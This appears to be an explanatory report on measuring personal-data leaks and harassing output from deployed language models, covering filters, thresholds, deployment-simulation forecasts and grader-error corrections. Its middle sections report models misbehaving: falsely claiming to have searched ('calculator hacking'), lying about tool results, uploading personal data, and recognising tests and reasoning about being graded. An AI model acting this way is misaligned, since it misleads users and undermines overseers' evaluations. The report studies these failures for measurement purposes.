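# Testing deployed language models for personal data leaks and harassing output, and setting moderation thresholds

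## What is tested: personal data, harassment and the filters around a model

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns from a very large body of training text. Once a company deploys the model in a product, such as a chat assistant or a customer-service tool, its errors reach real people. It may give out personal data, which is information that identifies a living person, alone or combined with other information (engineers usually write PII, for "personally identifiable information"). It may also write abuse aimed at somebody. Companies therefore place filters around the model, and testers have to measure how often the model itself fails, how many of those failures the filters catch, and how much harmless text the filters block.

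### One chat turn

Suppose a travel agent pastes a customer's angry email into a chat assistant and asks for a polite reply. The email contains the customer's name and phone number and a few insults about the agency's staff. The agent has done nothing wrong, but personal data and abusive language are both in the system before the model has written anything.

The prompt first goes through an input filter. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of these filters called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the system runs all enabled checks in parallel, and if any check flags the prompt, the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists Hate and Insults as separate content categories, each with a strength that the operator can adjust. The travel agent's prompt could well trigger the Insults filter, even though the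 insults came from the customer.

If the prompt passes, the model writes a response. Training acts as a control at this point, since developers train models to decline certain requests. But the model may also introduce new problems, such as adding a phone number that was not in the email or insulting a customer who insulted it. Many assistants can call tools, such as a web search or a customer database, and the model then uses the returned text as well.

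An output filter then checks the response. If the filter finds no problem, AWS's system returns the response unchanged; otherwise it substitutes a fixed message or masks the sensitive detail. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes masking, a form of redaction in which the filter replaces the detail with a label such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and leaves the rest of the text alone. Masking suits a summary of support calls but not the travel agent's letter, which needs the customer's name in its first line.

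The last stage is the log, the stored record of the exchange. If an operator has turned on logging of model calls, the AWS logs keep the original request unmasked. The PII filter also skips the text that a model passes to a tool and the results that the application returns to the model. A test that checks only the user's screen would miss all of this. Logs can leak. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a January 2025 case in which security researchers found an open database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories.

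AWS also updates the models behind its filters without any action by the operator, so earlier test results may no longer describe the current filter. AWS advises operators to keep testing.

### Memorised, inferred or read

Now suppose the assistant's reply contains a phone number that was not in the email. The model may have memorised it. A model has memorised text when it retains specific text from its training data, and this shows when it reproduces that text although nobody has supplied it. Researchers use the term "extraction" for using prompts to get memorised text out.

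A model can also infer a detail that nobody wrote down. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was given an online comment complaining of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". It concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. On a set of 520 real Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess at attributes such as location, income and sex was right about 85 percent of the time.

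A model may also reveal a personal detail that it has read in the prompt, in a retrieved document or on the web. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) asked several chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with an old home address. It seems to have found both in a PDF of a records request that he sent to a US agency in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined to give the number, though Perplexity readily gave a Signal user name.

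A number looks the same in the output whether the model memorised it, found it on a web page or gave it by mistake. ChatGPT made such a mistake when asked again, giving the number of a different Matt Novak, in Los Angeles. A tester who wants to measure memorisation therefore has to switch off search, keep the detail out of the prompt and have a record to check the answer against.

The leak rates in later sections are rates of memorised data only. Memorisation is easier to pin down than inference because, as Staab and colleagues point out, it can only involve text from the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text that somebody gives it. It is not obviously the larger danger. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4 percent dealt with the leakage of training data. Inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering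 of scattered public facts about a person together received less than 8 percent. (Nearly all the rest dealt with the exposure of users' chats by or through the provider.)

They go further and call verbatim recall of pre-training data an overrated threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. They worry more about fine-tuning, a later round of training on smaller datasets, because the model goes over the same examples repeatedly and those examples often come from users. That is a reason to test a model again after fine-tuning. Their view also implies that a product may reveal addresses, by inference or by search, even if its model has a very low memorisation rate.

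### When a phone number is a leak

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline, even if the number is available online.

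Both requests are for a phone number of the same official, so a program that searches responses for digits in the right pattern cannot tell the two answers apart. It also matters who supplied the data. When a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, OpenAI wants the model to comply because the user already has the list. A pattern search would report a leak on every row. Such a search is still useful for finding candidates, but a grader (a model or person that labels whether each response violates a written policy) has to decide which of them are leaks. The search can also miss leaks, because a response can identify somebody by age, job and town without containing any number or name.

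OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. With each company's own model as the judge, answers complied about 82 percent of the time for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. For example, OpenAI's rule on imminent physical harm calls for generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

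### Toxicity, harassment and quoted abuse

Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google, was for years the standard tool for measuring abusive text. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive somebody out of a discussion. The score is the likelihood that a reader will perceive the text as toxic, so a high score means many readers would object, not that the abuse is severe. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

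Toxicity is a broad label for rude or hateful language. Harassment is abuse aimed at a target, and a tester needs a written policy to define it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues of how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT, separates harassment from hate. It defines hate as abusive, demeaning or violent content that targets protected classes, and harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at any other person or group.

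Text can be toxic without being harassment. Discourse, a maker of forum software, warns in its guide to Perspective that curse words and insults among friends more easily cross the standard model's threshold. In an example from OpenAI, the model should comply when a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. A message can also be a threat without containing a rude word, as when a stranger writes, "I know which school your daughter goes to."

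The professor gets the roast because OpenAI lets users waive its rule against abuse of individuals, though not its rule against hateful content about protected groups. A grader therefore has to see the request as well as the response, and know which rule applies.

Quotations are also hard to judge, because the same hateful words can be acceptable in one response and a violation in another. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. A response that identifies the quotation as propaganda and criticises it is acceptable, but one that repeats the slogan with a remark that it was common at the time is a violation. The travel agent's assistant faces a milder version of this problem if the agent asks it to summarise the email, because it may have to repeat the customer's insults,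 which would not be harassment.

### Counting errors

A moderation classifier is a model that scores a prompt or response for violation while the system is running. The operator sets a threshold, and the system acts on every item that scores at or above it. Suppose that human reviewers have read 10,000 responses and found 100 that violate the harassment policy, and that the threshold is 0.7. These counts are invented:

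| | Violates the policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (0.7 or above) | 80 true positives | 120 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged (below 0.7) | 20 false negatives | 9,780 true negatives | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, here 120 out of 9,900, or 1.2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are true violations, here 80 out of 200, or 40 percent. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1.2 percent can still be wrong in 60 percent of its flags, because the first figure is a share of all acceptable responses and the second is a share of the flagged ones. Prevalence is the share of all responses that violate the policy, here 1 percent.

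The operating point is the combination of recall and false positive rate, and it changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier might catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 400 acceptable responses. Recall would rise to 90 percent and the false positive rate to 4 percent, while precision would fall to 18 percent.

Prevalence in real use can be far lower. Williams and colleagues found 63.4 harassing and 39.0 hateful responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in March 2026. At such rates, precision drops sharply even at the same operating point. Language models graded the responses, so the figures include the graders' errors. None of the study's 20 categories covers personal data.

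The same calculations apply to redaction tools, where the items are usually single personal details. Recall is then the share of names, numbers and addresses that the tool removes.

### The order of the work

Williams and colleagues sample recent conversations, with identifiers already removed, and have the new model write the next response in each. They look through these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not already listed. Then they fix the graders and estimate how often each kind occurs. After release, they repeat the measurement on live traffic.

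Testing for leaks and harassment can follow the same course, with the filters added. The tester samples real conversations and grades the responses to measure the prevalence of harassing and hateful output. Memorised personal data needs separate probes, partly because removing identifiers from the conversations also removes names that might have triggered a leak. The tester then runs the redaction tools and moderation classifiers on examples with known labels. These results are needed before choosing a threshold, because operating points can't be compared until they have been measured. The threshold determines the number of flags, and so how many cases the operator can escalate to a second model, a human reviewer or an outside authority. After launch, the tester repeats the same measurements on live traffic.

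## Building a test from real conversations

Before anyone uses a new model, its developer wants to know how often it will harass people. The model has no live traffic yet, so testers have usually relied on handwritten prompts or prompts chosen for their difficulty. These prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur in use.

### Hard prompts and typical prompts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds an insult of its own to 10 percent of its replies to abusive customer emails. In 100,000 requests, such emails lead to 10 harassing replies if they appear in one request in 1,000, and 200 if they appear in one in 50. A tester who writes 500 abusive emails can measure the 10 percent rate but not how common such emails are in real use. The tester will also miss some kinds of requests that lead to insults.

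A challenge set is a collection of test conversations chosen because models fail on them. OpenAI builds one from production traffic, the conversations people have with its released models. It reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

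No fixed factor converts these error rates into rates in real use. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9 percent of the challenge prompts about graphic violence and 6.7 percent of those about sexual content. In ChatGPT, however, violations were more common for sexual content (110.2 per 100,000 replies) than for violence (13.7). Four successive models had no failures on the extremism prompts, while the production rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

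Prompt selection can also distort a comparison between models. If a tester collects prompts that an old model failed on, the old model is bound to score badly on them, and a new model may look safer than it will be in ordinary use. For example, two earlier models scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

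A representative set consists of test conversations sampled at random from real use, so that its failure rates approximate those in deployment. However, it contains few rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of detection in its own experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, however serious it was. Testers therefore also need challenge sets for rare, severe failures, such as a threat that includes somebody's home address.

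### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation for building a representative set before release. The tester draws user turns at random from recent conversations with the model now in service, giving each turn the same chance of selection. Long conversations are therefore more likely to be sampled than short ones, just as they account for more of the model's replies. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying details before anyone uses the data. The tester then discards everything after the chosen user message. Williams and colleagues call what remains the prefix.

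The candidate model, the one awaiting release, now writes the next reply to each prefix. In the travel agent's case, it would receive the customer's email with the name and phone number removed, the request for a polite answer, and anything the older model had written earlier in the conversation. Because the test covers only this one reply, it would miss a quarrel that developed over several of the new model's turns. However, in preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

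An automated audit checks the replies for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. One such behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. After the model's release, OpenAI ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that the audit would have exposed this behaviour before release. The result is encouraging, but it is the only example so far, and the behaviour was fairly common.

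The tester then fixes the list of categories and the grader for each one. In OpenAI's work, the grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, which followed a written prompt for the category and labelled only the last reply. The share of replies it labels as violations is the forecast. After release, the tester runs the same graders, unchanged, on real conversations with the new model and compares the violation rate with the forecast.

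A forecast is more credible if its makers could not have adjusted it to fit the result. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on a public site on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anybody on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the forecasts they report without seeing the results, but did not make all of them before the release. For earlier models, the team worked retrospectively, using deployments that had already ended.

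The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team made forecasts for 20 categories, including harassment and hate, and forms of dishonesty such as inventing a tool's results.

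### How close the forecasts came

The easiest forecast is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. OpenAI's challenge set covers nine categories of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 and the challenge set in 7. Three of the challenge set's six misses were in extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

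Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenge set 16 times. It follows that on the 14 smaller changes the simulation was right 8 times and the challenge set 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. The simulation's advantage came from the large changes, which also matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Forecasting the rate itself is a harder test. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting double the actual rate counts as the same error whether that rate is low or high. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

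The simulation's rates had a correlation of just under 0.9 with GPT-5.4's, but copying the 20 published rates for GPT-5.2 would also have given a correlation of just under 0.9. A high correlation was easy to get because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and misbehaviour that was common in one model tended to be common in the next.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts would beat this assumption of no change, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where p is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no advantage).

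The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A tester does not know before release which group a category will fall into. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198.2. The rate of fabricated facts rose less, from 267.7 to 322.3, but the simulation forecast 127.2, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

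The team also compared the forecasts with rates estimated from the challenge set. For each category, they plotted the logarithm of the challenge-set failure rate against the logarithm of the production rate for three earlier models, fitted a straight line, and read off an estimate for GPT-5.4. These are six of the nine categories, in violations per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Estimate from challenge set | Simulation forecast | Actual rate |
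|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer in six of the nine categories, but the strength of that result depends on the version of the forecasts. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts from before the release and 0.006 with the April forecasts. The team then found a mistake in its challenge-set estimates, and correcting it gave a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

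The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall when the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### An unfaithful test or different users

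A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes, one from when GPT-5.2 was in service, as in the forecast, and one from when GPT-5.4 was in service.

Both runs used the same model and test environment, so any difference between their results, apart from sampling noise, comes from the change in prompts. The second run also used the same model and period as GPT-5.4's real traffic, so any gap between its rate and the production rate must come from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

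This is mostly good news, because a developer can repair a test environment but cannot control what users ask. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users. But the finding comes from one series of similar models, and a new feature that changed what people use the model for could make the old prompts a much poorer guide.

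Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search returns different pages a month later, and a file that the original conversation refers to may have changed. Testers also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because it might leak sensitive information during the test. For coding agents, which work through long series of commands, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. In one test, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent when it had them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

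OpenAI used this version to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The simulation was somewhat less convincing there, with 42.6 percent of the simulated continuations passing as real. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, a grade OpenAI gives to actions such as uploading personal data to an unapproved service. Here the method does cover leaks of personal data, though by an agent sending it somewhere rather than a model reciting it from memory.

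### Rates that move from week to week

A failure rate also changes while the same model stays in service. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates, the typical variation within one deployment was larger than the typical difference between consecutive deployments, although the biggest changes came with new models. Both users and OpenAI contribute to the variation within a deployment, since OpenAI revises the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, while a model is in use.

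The team drew its prefixes from a long period, about seven weeks for GPT-5.2, because a longer period may cover a wider range of uses. It now thinks the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. Week-to-week variation also complicates before-and-after comparisons. If harassment rises by a fifth in the week after a launch, the new model may not be the cause. To judge this, the tester needs to know how much the rate moved in the weeks before.

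### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models have become good at recognising tests, and they may behave differently when they recognise one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. If a model avoids insults only when a prompt looks artificial, a test made of artificial prompts will underestimate its harassment rate.

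To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests. The traditional evaluations were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real chats it mislabeled as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

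Before answering, the model wrote out its reasoning, which the team also searched for thoughts about how somebody might grade or monitor the model. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.08 percent of simulated ones, and from 0.8 to 76 percent of those in the traditional evaluations.

Those evaluations were coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive, and none tested for harassment or privacy. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also come from production traffic and do not have this problem. The near-100 percent figure is therefore a reason to distrust invented prompts, but it is little evidence about a challenge set of real conversations. The drawback of such a set is how its conversations were selected.

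Newer models may recognise a test even when it is built from real conversations. In the simulated coding tasks, 9.6 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs contained reasoning about being tested, compared with 2.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76 percent of the original traffic, according to OpenAI. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so the last figure is not a clean comparison. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post about their work suggests that such reasoning often follows a tool error or an unexpected change to a file, in real use as well as in simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, about the same gap as before. That makes it less likely that Astra's rate was lower only because it behaved better when it suspected a test, although a model can suspect a test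 without writing so.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers, who cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from people who were given free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats without identifying details.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well these old chats predict failure rates in current traffic. They took a random sample of about 100,000 chats, had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in production. The estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, so an estimate of 30 per 100,000 would often mean a true rate between 10 and 90. About 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor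 of 11 of the production rate, and the correlation was 0.65. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to decide how many human reviewers are needed.

Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three of the models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

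The weak point is agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most tied to it, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a job. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. The dataset is better suited to testing for harassment, which arises in ordinary chat. Graders can also recognise harassment from the conversation alone, whereas some forms of deception are hard to detect without the model's private reasoning, which companies usually withhold.

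These figures overstate how much an outsider can learn from WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems that run in production, while an outsider using a developer interface may get different filters and a different system prompt. They also checked their estimates against production rates that only OpenAI holds. And since WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT's models, it may predict OpenAI's failure rates better than other companies'.

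WildChat is still a natural choice for comparing companies' models, because companies cannot share their users' chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). They are not sure why, but they suggest, among other explanations, that both methods mainly measure how good a model is in general. GPT-5.4 may also have favored the other OpenAI models in the test. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

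### Whose conversations are missing

OpenAI's own samples leave out much of its models' traffic. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which aren't saved in the user's history), traffic from OpenAI's employees, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. They also excluded the API, through which other companies build products on the models, and they left out the coding agent Codex except in the coding experiments. For technical reasons, they dropped every conversation with a file attached. They note that their rates best describe the remaining traffic.

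It is hard to guess whether these gaps make the harassment figures too high or too low. Much of the personal data, however, is probably in the excluded traffic. Companies use the API and the Enterprise version to process customer and staff records, and people attach CVs, medical letters and spreadsheets of contacts. Some users presumably opt out or open a temporary chat because they want to discuss something private. If the travel agency's assistant ran on the API, the sample would include none of its conversations. It would also exclude the conversation in which a user uploads an alumni directory.

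Removing identifying details also limits what a test can detect, and this applies to WildChat too. It takes out names that might have prompted the model to give a memorised address, and testers can no longer see whether the new model repeats the customer's phone number where it should not. Testers can fill the gaps with invented details to see how a model handles personal data it has just read, but these details can't reveal memorisation, because an invented person has no address in the training data.

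A company that runs its own assistant can sample its own logs, including attachments and tool results, under the access rules that already protect them. It can also run the candidate model and the graders inside the same system. The test then covers the people and documents that the product deals with. However, the new replies create a second copy of their data, which the company must protect or delete.

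## Counting rare failures with imperfect graders

Suppose a tester replays 100,000 randomly sampled turns with a new model and finds no harassing replies. The true rate may still be above zero, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no harassing replies about 5 percent of the time, and at higher rates less often. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit at about 3/n after no events in n independent trials.

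### How many replies a rate needs

Once failures appear, the precision of the estimated rate depends on their number. The relative standard error of a count of rare, independent events is about one over the square root of the count, which is 13 percent for 60 events and 45 percent for 5. The 95 percent limits are about twice that far from the estimate. Sixty harassing replies in 100,000 are compatible with a true rate from 46 to 77 per 100,000, and five are compatible with a rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000.

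A tester needs about 100 failures to bring the relative error down to 10 percent. Finding that many takes about 158,000 replies at GPT-5.4's harassment rate in ChatGPT (63.4 per 100,000) and about 2.2 million at its extremism rate (4.6 per 100,000).

Comparing two models is harder because both rates are uncertain. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues had roughly 200,000 conversations for one model and 700,000 for the other, so the standard error of the difference is at least 6 per 100,000, and chance alone could easily produce a rise of 7.4.

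A count of zero also prevents a tester from calculating by what factor a forecast was off, because no multiple of zero is positive. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure and half an acceptable reply to the sample, so K failures in N replies give a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). No failures in 100,000 replies then gives a best guess of 0.5 per 100,000, though the upper limit is still six times as high.

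The team also calculated how common a new, unlisted kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 turns, or 1.4 times per 100,000. But a misbehaviour with exactly that underlying rate would have nearly a 50 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 percent for each. To reach ten occurrences that reliably, a misbehaviour needs an expected count of about 20, or 2.9 per 100,000. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, but the limit of 2.9 per 100,000 holds only if the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times.

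### Correcting for the grader's errors

When failures are rare, many flagged replies may not be real failures, though this report has so far counted them all as real. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a language model for daily estimates of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1 percent of views are violations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because missing a tenth of them lowers the measured rate by a tenth, however rare violations are.

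Two figures describe such a grader: its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged (one minus the false positive rate). The observed rate combines correct and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

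true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.9995 flags 100 replies per 100,000. About 50 of the flags are false. The other 50 are 90 percent of the true violations, so the true rate is about 56 per 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. The observed rate in each row here is 100 per 100,000:

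| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9999 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.9995 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.9991 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 0.9995 | 63 |

If the assumed specificity is below 0.9990, the corrected rate is negative, which means either the assumed value is too low or the flag count is low by chance.

To estimate specificity, a tester needs people to check a great many replies. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 acceptable replies and find that the grader flagged 10. The estimated specificity is 0.9995, but a count of 10 is compatible with a false positive rate from 24 to 92 per 100,000. The corrected rate could then be anything from about 9 to 84 per 100,000, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of flags.

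*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the count of flags. It also derives the split of human labels between acceptable and violating replies that makes the interval shortest. For the grader in this example, that split is about 70 acceptable replies for every violating one. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when reviewers have found only a few false positives.

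The correction also assumes the human label is correct. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least that share of the acceptable items. Such test sets may contain many borderline cases, but a reviewer whose error rate is near 1 percent cannot establish that a grader's is 0.05 percent. At the least, a second person should read every reply on which the reviewer and the grader disagree.

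The rates that Williams and colleagues report are not corrected for grader errors. A false positive rate of 0.03 percent would account for half of GPT-5.4's measured harassment. The same graders scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so a constant number of false flags would make the two look proportionally closer than they are. If the forecast was 10, the true rate was 20 and false flags added 30 to each, the tester would see 40 and 50.

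### When the correction fails

A grader's error rates, measured on an old model's replies, may not hold for later models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if violations become more or less common, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a new model quotes customers' abuse more often, however, false flags might rise from 50 to 80 per 100,000, and the old correction would then overestimate harassing replies by 33 per 100,000.

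Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when graders judged whether exam answers were correct. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5. Sharing one correction between the two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Fiedler recommends checking this measure for each model. However, when failures are rare, a grader can score high on this measure and still raise many false flags, as in the worked example, where the grader scores 0.90 and half of its flags are false.

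No correction can help if the grader gives every conversation the same verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated quality check on a coffee brand's ordering assistant. The check passed all 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not on these notes. A tester should therefore measure sensitivity on the same grader output that is used for the count.

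### Choosing what people read

A purely random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time. At a true rate of 56 per 100,000, a reviewer who reads 10,000 replies will find five or six violations on average.

Reviewers can read more of the replies that a classifier scores highly, as long as the tester weights the results. A reply that had a one in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 replies. Suppose reviewers read every high-scoring reply and find 300 violations, read one in 20 of the middle group and find 10, and read one in 1,000 of the rest and find none. The estimate is 300 + (10 × 20), or 500 violations. The classifier's score affects only which replies people read, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that every reply has some chance of selection.

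Pinterest samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. According to Dobi and colleagues, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. In a simulation where 0.5 percent of posts were violations, the method narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent.

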